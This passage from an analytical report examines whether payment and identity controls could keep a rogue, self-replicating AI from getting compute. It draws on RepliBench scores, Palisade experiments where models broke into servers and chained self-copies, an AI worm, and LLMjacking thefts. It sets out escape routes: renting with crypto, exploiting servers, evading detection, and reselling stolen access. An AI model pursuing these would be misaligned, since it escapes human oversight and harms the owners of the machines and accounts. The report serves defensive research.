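How much a freeze achieves would depend on how the copies share money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

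- All the copies use one wallet, so that whoever controls it can starve them all by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. Defenders would have to find and freeze every wallet separately.
- Each copy has its own wallet but pays part of its surplus into a second one that it shares with its developer.

Qu and colleagues expect that the first arrangements to appear will be those that pay the developer, because people who build such agents will want to earn money from them. A rogue AI has no developer to pay, so it would have good reason to give each copy its own wallet.

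Marino and Juels doubt that these controls would stop a determined user. Some cryptocurrency exchanges enforce identity rules badly, some are in countries with few rules, and some services disguise where money came from. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though their issuers can freeze them. Controls on cryptocurrency are therefore likely to stop some purchases and miss others.

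Whether a leaky control is worth having depends on what else defenders are doing. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies persists when it starts new ones faster than defenders remove them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Suppose a rogue AI starts twelve copies of itself a week and defenders shut down ten, so the population grows by two. If a payment control blocked a quarter of the AI's purchases, and the AI couldn't try again elsewhere, it would start only nine copies a week and the population would shrink by one. The same control would achieve much less if defenders shut down only two copies a week, because the population would still grow by seven.

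Money alone also doesn't protect a copy that can't move to another machine. In the four-stage path that Qu and colleagues lay out, an agent at the second stage can pay its own costs but still depends on one host or one account tied to an identity. Closing that account stops the agent "irrespective of its balance". It can start replacements on other machines only at the third stage. They conclude that central control by governments and cloud companies "affects prevalence, not existence", meaning it would make such agents rarer but not prevent them. That seems a fair reading of the cryptocurrency evidence, although they acknowledge that nobody has yet built such an agent in full.

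### Free trials and fake accounts

An AI could avoid paying, at least for a while, by using free trials and promotional credits. It would still need an account, and usually a new one each time an offer ran out. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, shows that criminals already do this on a large scale. He works for Okta, which sells identity software, and his team spent several months investigating people who sell cheap access to AI models.

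One seller was using $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud to supply its customers with Anthropic's models. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Another seller said its low prices came from credits for start-ups, though its description of its own business may not be reliable. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. Kirk says that criminals use bots to register fake accounts and then pool the credits, but gives no figure for how much start-up credit they have obtained.

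Kirk's best measurement comes from an AI video company that offered free trials. Over one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. The people behind them used disposable email addresses and invented identities. The figure shows how easily software can apply for accounts, but Kirk doesn't say how many attempts succeeded. Fake sign-ups can also leave an obvious pattern, because real customers don't try to join hundreds of times from the same address.

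These schemes mainly provide access to hosted models. A rogue AI that wanted to run its own weights would need credits that cover GPUs. A $100 credit that did so would pay for 50 to 100 hours on an A100. To run for a year, the AI would need 88 to 176 such credits and would have to move to a new account every two to four days, facing the GPU quotas for new accounts each time. A single start-up grant of $350,000 would rent two H100s for five to eight years at the prices Air and colleagues give, but it is practical for companies that give grants of that size to speak to the applicant first.

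Kirk recommends passkeys, a form of login that relies on a secret stored on a device and is hard to create in bulk. Okta hadn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracked. That is weak evidence that they would keep working, because Okta sells this kind of protection and criminals may not have needed to defeat passkeys while easier targets remained. Passkeys also don't establish who the customer is, but they make it harder to open a hundred accounts, which could be enough to stop a rogue AI from using small credits to keep itself running.

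### When banks cut off spammers

There is little direct evidence about cutting off an AI's payments, but researchers have studied what happens when banks and card networks stop serving criminals. The best-known case is email spam advertising drugs, counterfeit software and similar goods. In the early 2010s, most efforts against spam focused on filtering messages or blocking websites. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced the whole business, from the email to the bank that collected the customer's money.

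Researchers collected three months of data on spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites, according to The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters. The card transactions showed which banks were acting for the sellers. Three financial companies, in Azerbaijan, Denmark and Nevis, handled 95% of the card transactions for the drugs and herbal remedies the researchers bought, according to Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime. One Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the purchases, according to the researchers' own page at ICIR, an internet research center.

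The researchers proposed that Western banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. They argued, in a passage quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, that a modest number of undercover purchases could keep a blacklist up to date, and that banks could update it far faster than spammers could arrange new banking. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community", since spammers could replace a blocked website more easily than a bank.

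The 2011 study measured how concentrated the banking was, which doesn't prove that a cut-off would work. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) then studied efforts to undermine the payment networks behind goods advertised through spam and other abuse, making hundreds of test purchases over two years. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the data suggested companies whose brands were abused already had the means to stop much of this trade, and might achieve more than tougher laws would. A brand owner could buy from a counterfeit site, trace the account that received the payment and complain to Visa or MasterCard.

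Some sellers adapted. In a 2016 talk described by USENIX (2016), an association of computing researchers, McCoy said that online shops selling counterfeit electronics and luxury goods had turned to "bullet-proof" card processors, which specialize in keeping such shops connected to the card networks. These processors had become essential to the shops' profits as brand owners stepped up their complaints. This is displacement, but it also suggests that the complaints were hurting the shops, which would hardly have needed specialist help otherwise. The counterfeit trade was still going four years after the 2012 study, and investigators were still making test purchases and filing complaints.

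### Merchants and buyers

Banks that acted against spam were stopping criminals from being paid. A rogue AI renting a GPU would be the one paying, so some of the lessons from spam are harder to apply.

A spam merchant needed thousands of ordinary people to be able to pay. Most of them had cards and few had cryptocurrency, so a merchant who lost card processing also lost most of the customers. The AI needs only a payment method that one seller at a time will accept, whether or not the general public trusts it. If its card stops working and it has cryptocurrency, it can move to a seller that accepts that, and the only drawback may be a higher price. So switching payment methods is likely to be easier for the AI than it was for the merchants, provided that sellers who accept cryptocurrency still have GPUs to rent.

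Payment controls may also lose their advantage in speed. Banks could blacklist a merchant faster than the merchant could find a new bank, but a customer can open an account with some GPU sellers in minutes. The sign-up attempts that Okta recorded suggest that software can keep applying far faster than human investigators can respond. Automatic checks at sign-up could restore some of the advantage, as could making new accounts wait a few days before they get GPUs.

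Test purchases carry over to GPU rental much better. Investigators could try to rent GPUs as an unidentified customer and record which sellers let them. This would be cheap, because an hour on an A100 costs a dollar or two, and it would replace anecdotes about lax sellers with figures. Card networks could then pressure those sellers as they did merchants of counterfeit goods. Any seller with ordinary customers needs to accept cards, so the threat of losing card processing could persuade it to check customers who pay in cryptocurrency too. Unlike a counterfeit shop, it could comply and still have a legitimate business.

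However, cutting off a GPU seller from card payments would be harsher than cutting off a spam merchant, which harmed few honest people. Most of a GPU seller's customers are honest, and many may like the seller because it asks few questions. Card networks would need good evidence before they cut off a lawful company for having loose rules, particularly when no general law requires it to identify its customers. This pressure wouldn't affect sellers that deal only in cryptocurrency.

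Nobody has shown that GPU sellers depend on as few banks as the spammers did, or that lenient sellers have only a small share of the market. If a handful of companies supplied most of the GPUs available without checks, a few complaints could remove most of that supply. If hundreds of small sellers did, closing them one by one would resemble the long campaign against counterfeit shops. That campaign made selling counterfeits less profitable, which was a reasonable goal against people who would quit once they stopped making money. An AI whose only goal is to keep running might accept much higher prices, because it could spend everything it earned on renting GPUs.

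## Controlled tests of AI agents obtaining compute

A rogue AI can take advantage of a cheap GPU and a careless seller only if it can do the renting by itself, and of a badly protected server only if it can break in and get a model running there. Researchers have tested both abilities. They have mostly tested the skills needed for paying separately, while the main hacking tests require an agent to complete the whole sequence, from finding a weakness to starting a working copy.

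### Scoring the skills separately

The broadest set of tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Its benchmark RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four domains:

- obtaining weights, which for a closed model means copying them out of the developer's systems;
- obtaining compute, and the money to pay for it;
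- replicating onto compute, which means getting a copy to run on the new machine;
- persisting, which means keeping access to that machine.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. That is a fairly low bar. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

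$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts passes 50% once *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, reaches about 6.7%. Whether it is reasonable to assume ten attempts depends on what happens after a failure. An AI can retry a failed installation on a machine it already controls, but if it fails an identity check, the seller may close its account and is unlikely to allow nine more tries.

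AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI also reported scores by domain for the five strongest models it tested in the third quarter of 2025. The best were 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persisting and 46% for replicating onto compute, so the models were better at obtaining a machine than at setting up a copy on it.

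The 84% figure matters most for payment controls, but it is hard to interpret. AISI mentions two relevant tasks, buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require, but doesn't give separate scores for them. A model could get a high average by nearly always completing the purchase and often failing the identity check. This is plausible because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Grey and Segerie's survey both reported that models had trouble with identity checks.

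An AI that can buy compute but can't pass an identity check depends on sellers who don't require one, so making those sellers require it would stop the AI. If the AI can also pass the check, defenders need another control. The financial service runs the identity check that AISI describes, so an AI with cryptocurrency might never face one if a seller accepts it as payment.

All of these tasks are simplified versions of what an AI would face in practice. AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. As a rough illustration, if the four best scores were the chances of completing four independent steps, an AI would complete all four about 22% of the time. An open-weight model could skip the first step and would succeed about 27% of the time. These percentages aren't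 forecasts, because the scores are averages over sets of tasks and may come from different models.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without prompting. But the scores are from 2025, and tests from 2026 show that models released since then are much better at installing copies, so the 46% in particular is probably out of date.

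### Earning and paying over a longer period

RepliBench tests whether an agent can make a purchase, but an AI that buys compute also has to keep paying for it. Two projects from 2026 studied this over longer periods, although neither involved an AI renting GPUs.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a fixed monthly budget and would stop running if it used up that budget. The researchers didn't give the agents day-to-day instructions, but they had to create the agents' accounts because an agent could not get an identity or a wallet on its own. The agents then had trouble making money. Mass posting attracted little interest, websites blocked some of their attempts to earn, and login failures accumulated as the budgets ran down.

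The first money any of the agents earned was $5, around day 85. At the prices Air and colleagues give, that would rent an A100 for 2.5 to 5 hours. The agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week from blog posts did far better, but it had a different job. The OpenLife agents could choose their own activities, and the researchers were studying whether they would show lifelike behavior, not trying to maximize their earnings. The researchers also kept changing the software during the project, and they call it a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment. The agents' need for human help with accounts is more informative than the $5, because even an agent that earns well needs somewhere to put the money.

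Once an agent has a funded wallet and a willing seller, renting servers takes very little intelligence. For *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote a program that rents ordinary servers with Bitcoin and uses them to share freely licensed videos. The program contains no language model. Every twelve hours, the software on each server follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend the server's lease, rent another server to run a copy of the program, or do nothing. A server about to run out of money sends what is left to another server.

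Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days. It started 268 servers in that time and lost 190.

The simulation leaves out most of what payment controls would do. The seller always accepted the money, the income was made up, and nobody tried to shut the servers down. The fleet gained a net 78 servers in 510 days. A defender who removed one extra server a week would have cancelled nearly all of that gain, unless the remaining servers had spent their spare income on replacements. Still, the result shows that recurring bills are not much of an obstacle in themselves. They hinder an AI only if somebody refuses a payment or the AI stops earning.

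### Breaking in and installing a copy

Early replication experiments did not test how an AI would get a machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave an agent direct access to its target machine. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate. That result concerns models' willingness to replicate rather than their ability to, and it seems to depend heavily on the situation, since AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

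Much like Pan and colleagues' agent, an AI that has just rented a server has access to a machine and has to get itself running there. In the Palisade Research experiments by Air and colleagues (May 2026), the agent also had to break into the machine. In the basic version, it started on one machine and had to get into another, which ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw, and then install a model there. The researchers gave it a single prompt and no further help, and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

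| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
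| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

Models sometimes refused the task, and Air and colleagues left those runs out of their headline rates. This is probably the right choice for assessing a rogue AI, since an AI that wanted to copy itself would have no reason to refuse. But the rates are imprecise because there were few runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%.

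The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen weights that the researchers had placed on the starting machine, so Opus 4.6's 81% measures how well it installs another developer's model. To copy itself, a rogue Claude would need its own weights, and perhaps much more hardware than the two H100s that ran the Qwen copy. Qwen3.6-27B is a better example of an AI that can spread itself today, since it moved its own weights and needs only one A100.

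When the Claude models failed, it was usually after they had broken into the target. Opus 4 obtained full control in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 runs and produced six working copies, while Opus 4.6 produced 29. The success rate thus rose from 6% to 81% in nine months almost entirely because the models got better at installation. A rogue AI also needs that skill on a rented server, so the same progress has made the paid route easier.

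Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They set up four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and installed itself there, the new copy did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working.

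One successful chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If every step succeeded a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's first step did, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers separately tested the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, restarting the agent at each stage. Copies made a working copy in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third.

### How easy the targets were

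Air and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the break-in. Each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and no web application firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. The applications stored login details for the server itself, which real ones rarely do, so a real intruder would usually need further steps. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack.

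Most importantly, every target had a GPU with enough memory and enough free disk space for the model's weights, which take up about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Few servers on the internet have these. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that are reachable and vulnerable to current open-weight models, but they didn't test this.

Suppose that one server in a thousand had a suitable GPU and a flaw that the agent could exploit as easily as those in Palisade's tests. An agent with a 33% success rate would have to examine about 3,000 servers for each working copy, and one with an 81% success rate about 1,200. If only one server in a million qualified, both numbers would be a thousand times larger. An AI that could search more widely or exploit harder flaws would find more targets. But nobody has published a good estimate of the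 proportion of servers that are vulnerable and have a suitable GPU, so a high success rate against prepared targets is weak evidence of how much compute an AI could steal.

The tests may also underestimate what is possible in some respects. The researchers used general-purpose agent software and did not fine-tune any model for replication. Someone who wanted these attacks to work would put more effort into both the software and the fine-tuning.

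### A worm on a network of 33 machines

The University of Toronto prototype worm that Clark described gives some idea of how much difference better software can make. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (servers, office computers and smaller connected devices), each with at least one planted flaw. Across 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network.

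The worm had to choose its own targets within the network, so the test was more demanding than Palisade's in that respect. The network also included three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Using published advisories, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. New flaws appear all the time, so an AI with this ability wouldn't run out of vulnerable machines just because owners had fixed the old flaws.

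However, at most five of the 20 infected machines counted as running a model, because the researchers had designated only five of the 33 machines as GPU machines. Copies on the other machines sent their requests to a model elsewhere. Five GPUs running for the full seven days would provide 840 GPU-hours, slightly more than it takes to run gpt-oss-120b for a month. Even the five GPU machines were partly simulated in the main experiment, because the researchers were short of GPUs and ran the model on a shared pool. In separate tests on machines with real GPUs, the full installation succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

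That is about twice Qwen3.6-27B's rate in the Palisade tests, even though Guan and colleagues' 2025 model also ran on one A100. This is probably because they wrote special tools to handle the installation after finding that the model kept making errors without them. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the higher rate suggests that an AI may only need better tools, rather than more intelligence, to copy itself more reliably. A human could supply those tools, or a capable model could write them.

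Guan and colleagues argue that because the worm runs on stolen compute, each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra, and that controls at AI companies, such as limits on use, don't apply to it. Payment controls don't apply either, since there is no payment to block. But an infection can still alert the victim, and this experiment couldn't measure that risk because the researchers deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the fair point that the experiment is better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and that ordinary measures, such as patching, cutting off infected machines and dividing up the network, still stop the spread.

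Some other AI worms don't get compute for a model. The one in *AgentWorm* (2026), for example, spread among agents that were already running. It had a 63% success rate in an isolated test network.

### Comparing the two routes

The best score for obtaining compute in RepliBench, 84%, and the 81% that Opus 4.6 achieved in Palisade's tests can't be used to compare how hard it is to pay for compute and to break in. The RepliBench score covers part of the process and Palisade's covers nearly all of it, and the models are from different years. Each test also leaves out much of what makes its route difficult. An AI that pays has to find a steady income and get past a real seller's checks, while one that steals has to find a GPU that has been left exposed.

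Open-weight models that fit on one GPU can already break into poorly protected machines, so a fairly wide range of AIs may now be able to take over a poorly protected GPU server if they found one, but not a well-defended data centre. Whether payment controls would keep such an AI from getting compute depends on how many poorly protected GPU servers there are.

Buying compute would be easier to test realistically than stealing it. Researchers can't lawfully have an agent attack strangers' servers, but with suitable safeguards they could have one make test purchases from GPU sellers and measure how much card screening and identity checks each reduce its success.

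Live tests have become harder to justify, though. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. These precautions are sensible, but they may push researchers back towards simulated sellers and networks, where results are less informative about real ones.

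### Keeping the compute

None of these experiments measured whether an AI could hold on to compute for months while people tried to take it away. Palisade's runs ended once a copy answered requests, or after the third step of the chain. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week and the simulated fleet of servers lasted 510 days, but neither faced opposition. RepliBench does have tasks on persistence, and the best model scored 70%, but these tasks are also simplified.

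Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies take far longer to detect an intrusion, with a median of 10 days according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. The researchers also point out that companies that work with AI routinely copy large models and run them on GPUs, so an intruder's copy might not stand out there.

Ten days on one GPU is 240 GPU-hours, a third of what a single copy needs for a month. If every stolen machine lasted ten days, an AI would need 36 or 37 of them to keep one copy running for a year. At a 33% success rate, which assumes targets as easy as Palisade's, it would have to attempt about 110 break-ins, and each attempt could be noticed. An AI that rented the same GPU by the month would make twelve payments. The ten-day figure comes from intrusions of all kinds, and owners might notice a busy GPU much sooner, or much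 later if they rarely use the machine. If they took a month, the AI would need only about twelve machines a year.

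## Records of stolen AI accounts

Criminals have been running AI models on other people's accounts since at least 2024. These thefts give some idea of how long unpaid access lasts when the account's owner can end it at any time, which the controlled tests didn't measure. Most of the records concern LLMjacking, the theft of access to hosted models.

### The theft from METR

One of the best-documented victims is METR, the non-profit behind the usual definition of a self-sustaining rogue AI. According to its 31 August statement (METR 2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents in March 2026 on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's account for publicly available models. A flaw in an AI-written app on the server silently switched off the app's login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker took the key and used it for three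 weeks.

In that time the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker got nothing else of value. METR restricts access to its more sensitive keys, such as those for unreleased models or models without the usual safeguards, and this researcher had none of them.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its own evaluations use huge amounts of AI, and staff had become used to strange error messages that often meant nothing. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider was refusing because the account had gone over its rate limit. Because METR wasn't paying, no budget limited the spending, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on a key like this one.

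The theft ended after METR realized that the large increase in use wasn't part of an evaluation. It traced the activity to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the credentials and alerted the AI company. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible. In May, attackers targeted METR in a separate campaign. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They apparently got no private data, but METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

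### What the credits would have rented

Spread over 21 days, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. The prices that Air and colleagues give for a pair of H100s work out at $2.50 to $4 an hour for each GPU, so the same money would have rented

$$\frac{1{,}190}{4} \approx 300 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1{,}190}{2.50} \approx 480$$

The total is 150,000 to 240,000 GPU-hours, equal to about 300 to 480 H100s running day and night for three weeks. Each of those GPUs could have run a copy of gpt-oss-120b. The total is only 2% to 3% of the 7.2 million GPU-hours that ten thousand GPUs provide in thirty days. This is a lot of compute for an AI trying to survive but very little for one trying to train a successor.

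The thief didn't have 300 GPUs, however. An API key doesn't let its holder load other weights, so a rogue AI with METR's key couldn't have installed a copy of itself. The provider's prices also have to cover expenses besides GPUs, such as staff and training, so the machines that handled the thief's requests may have cost much less than $600,000 to run.

An agent built on a hosted model could have run for three weeks using METR's key and a cheap server for its program, but an AI with its own weights would still have needed a GPU. The accounting firm KPMG says that a stolen key without a spending cap can be worth more to criminals than a rack of compromised servers. That is plausible for someone selling access to models, but an AI that needs somewhere to run its own weights would be better off with the servers. Some stolen cloud credentials give access to both models and servers. SiliconANGLE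 reports that an attacker used a stolen cloud credential in April 2026 to start GPU machines at the victim's expense.

### Billing as an alarm

The METR case suggests that billing gives customers a reason to watch what they use. METR had no bill to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits, not a direct loss. The AI developer bore the cost of running the models, but METR was the one that could recognize that the requests weren't its own.

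A monthly invoice might not have helped much, though, because the three-week theft could have begun and ended between two invoices. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no limit on use and just add up the charges for each billing period. A victim may therefore learn of a theft only after the thief has used an enormous amount. At the average rate of the METR theft, thirty days would have cost about $857,000. PYMNTS's *The CFO's Guide to LLMjacking* similarly says that companies' normal checks on outgoing payments weren't designed for fraudulent costs that build up at machine speed.

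Alerts and spend caps work faster because they depend on current use. In February 2026, a three-person company in Mexico received a bill of $82,314 after somebody used its key for Google's Gemini models for about 48 hours, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026). The company normally spent $180 a month. If the charges built up evenly, at about $1,700 an hour, a cap of $500 would have stopped the thief in around 18 minutes while still letting the company spend nearly three times its usual amount.

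METR would have found it harder to choose a cap, because an organization that sometimes uses huge amounts of AI for a few days has to set its cap high enough for those days, and a thief can then use that much on all the other days. A cap is also much safer if the stolen key can't change it. Unit 42 warns that intruders who take over a privileged developer account can remove its billing limits and disable its alerts.

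Companies that don't use AI can get these bills too. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that in several cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's cloud account. An alert for any AI spending would catch that quickly, but it wouldn't help a company that runs a model on its own hardware, where a thief's requests produce no separate charge.

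### Larger and faster thefts

Some organizations lost more than METR in 2026. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes several cases. Intruders ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day at some victims, enough to rent 1,000 to 1,700 H100s for that day. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before the intruders lost access.

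| Victim | Value of the use | Recorded time | What ended or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | METR recognized the use as unauthorized and replaced its credentials |
| Company in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 | About two days | Not reported |
| Company whose keys supplied the reseller Jet Night, 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Over 500,000 requests in under eight hours | Not reported for this victim |
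| Unit 42's client | Nearly $1 million | Not reported | Discovery and containment |
| CrowdStrike's case, May 2026 | No final bill given | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | A rate limit slowed it |

Based on Help Net Security's Jet Night figures, each request would have cost about $2 if the whole bill came from those eight hours. That is expensive for one request, but possible if users were sending long documents or large amounts of code. The bill may also include use outside the eight hours.

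The case from the security company CrowdStrike shows that a provider can limit a theft before the victim knows about it. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, until throttling restricted further activity. Throttling slows an account that sends too many requests at once, which limits how much compute anyone can use in an hour, but it isn't a payment control and doesn't identify the thief. CrowdStrike (2026) says the campaign had a "large-scale financial and operational impact", but it is hard to tell how large without a final bill.

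### Who pays whom

Most of these thieves weren't using the models themselves. CrowdStrike believed that many of the 200,000 requests came from the attacker's customers. Google found that one group often breaks into companies while another collects the stolen access and resells it to subscribers. Google calls these resale services LLM Mixers, and Unit 42 calls similar businesses transfer stations.

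Subscribers pay the reseller, usually much less than the official price. The reseller either steals the keys itself or gets them from intruders, who may sell them through brokers. The AI provider sees valid requests from a real customer's account, so it charges that customer for the subscribers' use.

Jet Night offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google thinks the service could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. Bringing in $1 million would take nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60, so the criminals probably earned far less from that victim than the victim was charged.

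A rogue AI could resell stolen access too, and spend the income on GPUs. At Jet Night's price, it would need 12 to 24 subscribers to cover a month's rent for one A100. Renting GPUs would give it somewhere to put its weights, which a stolen key can't provide. But it would have to collect money from its subscribers and then find a GPU seller willing to take it, and payment controls could stop it at either step.

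It may be easier to stop the sellers of stolen access from collecting money. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), by Cohen and Fogel of the AI security company Pillar Security, describes a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60% and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Like the spam merchants whom banks cut off, it needed large numbers of people to be able to pay it. If PayPal closed the marketplace's account, it would lose customers who don't have cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel said in January 2026 that the marketplace was still operating.

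A rogue AI with a cryptocurrency wallet could also buy access to hosted models through a transfer station, without having to steal a key or pass a provider's checks. But Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may send requests to inferior models and search users' sessions for sensitive data. If the AI used one to plan its escape, it would be showing its plans to criminals, who might blackmail it or sell the information.

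The resale market is larger than the trade in stolen keys. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial sellers, attributes their growth to the cost of official services and restrictions on which countries can use them. Some of the supply comes from free trials and other free access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage this free access, 93% of them created that year. The security company Truesec cites the discovery of almost 33,000 internet addresses with software for distributing and reselling AI access, but that figure doesn't show how many used stolen keys.

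Providers have a weaker financial reason to stop this than to stop card fraud, which leaves the seller unpaid. When a thief uses a stolen key, the customer usually owes the money, and Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering it. The Mexican company said Google hadn't offered to adjust its bill, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Providers still have reason to act, because they may lose the customer, or never get paid if the bill bankrupts it. Okta reports that some providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their saved payment cards.

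### How far to trust the figures

Security companies supply most of this evidence, and nearly all of them sell protection against the thefts they describe. Unit 42's account, for example, ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Selling protection gives the companies a reason to publicize the worst cases, though it doesn't make those cases false. METR's statement is more convincing because METR was admitting an embarrassing mistake and had nothing to sell. The Mexican bill is less certain than its exact figure suggests, because the story comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers.

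The most frequently repeated figure, $46,000 a day, isn't an observed loss at all. The cloud security company Sysdig calculated it in 2024 as the worst case for a customer whose thief used the full quota for Anthropic's Claude 2 in four regions, all day long. The quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, a token being a short piece of text, and the average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000} \times 0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = 46{,}080 \text{ dollars a day}$$

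*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (Sysdig, 2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for newer models, but this was another projection. The thefts Sysdig observed were smaller, with about 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them in three hours on one day in July 2024. Around 95% of the prompts it analyzed were for role-playing. Google's cases from 2026 passed $100,000 in a day, so the projection no longer looks exaggerated as an estimate of what can happen, but multiplying it by the number of stolen keys would still be wrong.

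Counts of attacks are even harder to turn into amounts of compute. The 35,000 attack sessions associated with Operation Bizarre Bazaar came from several groups, and Cohen and Fogel recorded them over 40 days on a honeypot, a decoy set up to look like a poorly protected AI system. The sessions show that people are constantly looking for exposed models, but they were attempts on a decoy rather than thefts from real companies. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed more at getting into companies' internal systems than at using their models.

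Shivam reports that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of those CrowdStrike observed in a year. Another 8% were techniques for causing damage, most often by running up the victim's costs. CrowdStrike classified the techniques using a standard catalogue that covers only attacks on AI systems, so the figures don't mean that 16% of all cyberattacks involved LLMjacking.

Google and Unit 42 may also be describing the same case, since both report a bill of nearly $1 million without naming the victim. Undetected thefts are a much bigger gap in the records. Victims are more likely to notice large thefts, so the published cases probably exaggerate the size of a typical theft. They may well understate how long one lasts, because a thief who uses little can go unnoticed for longer.

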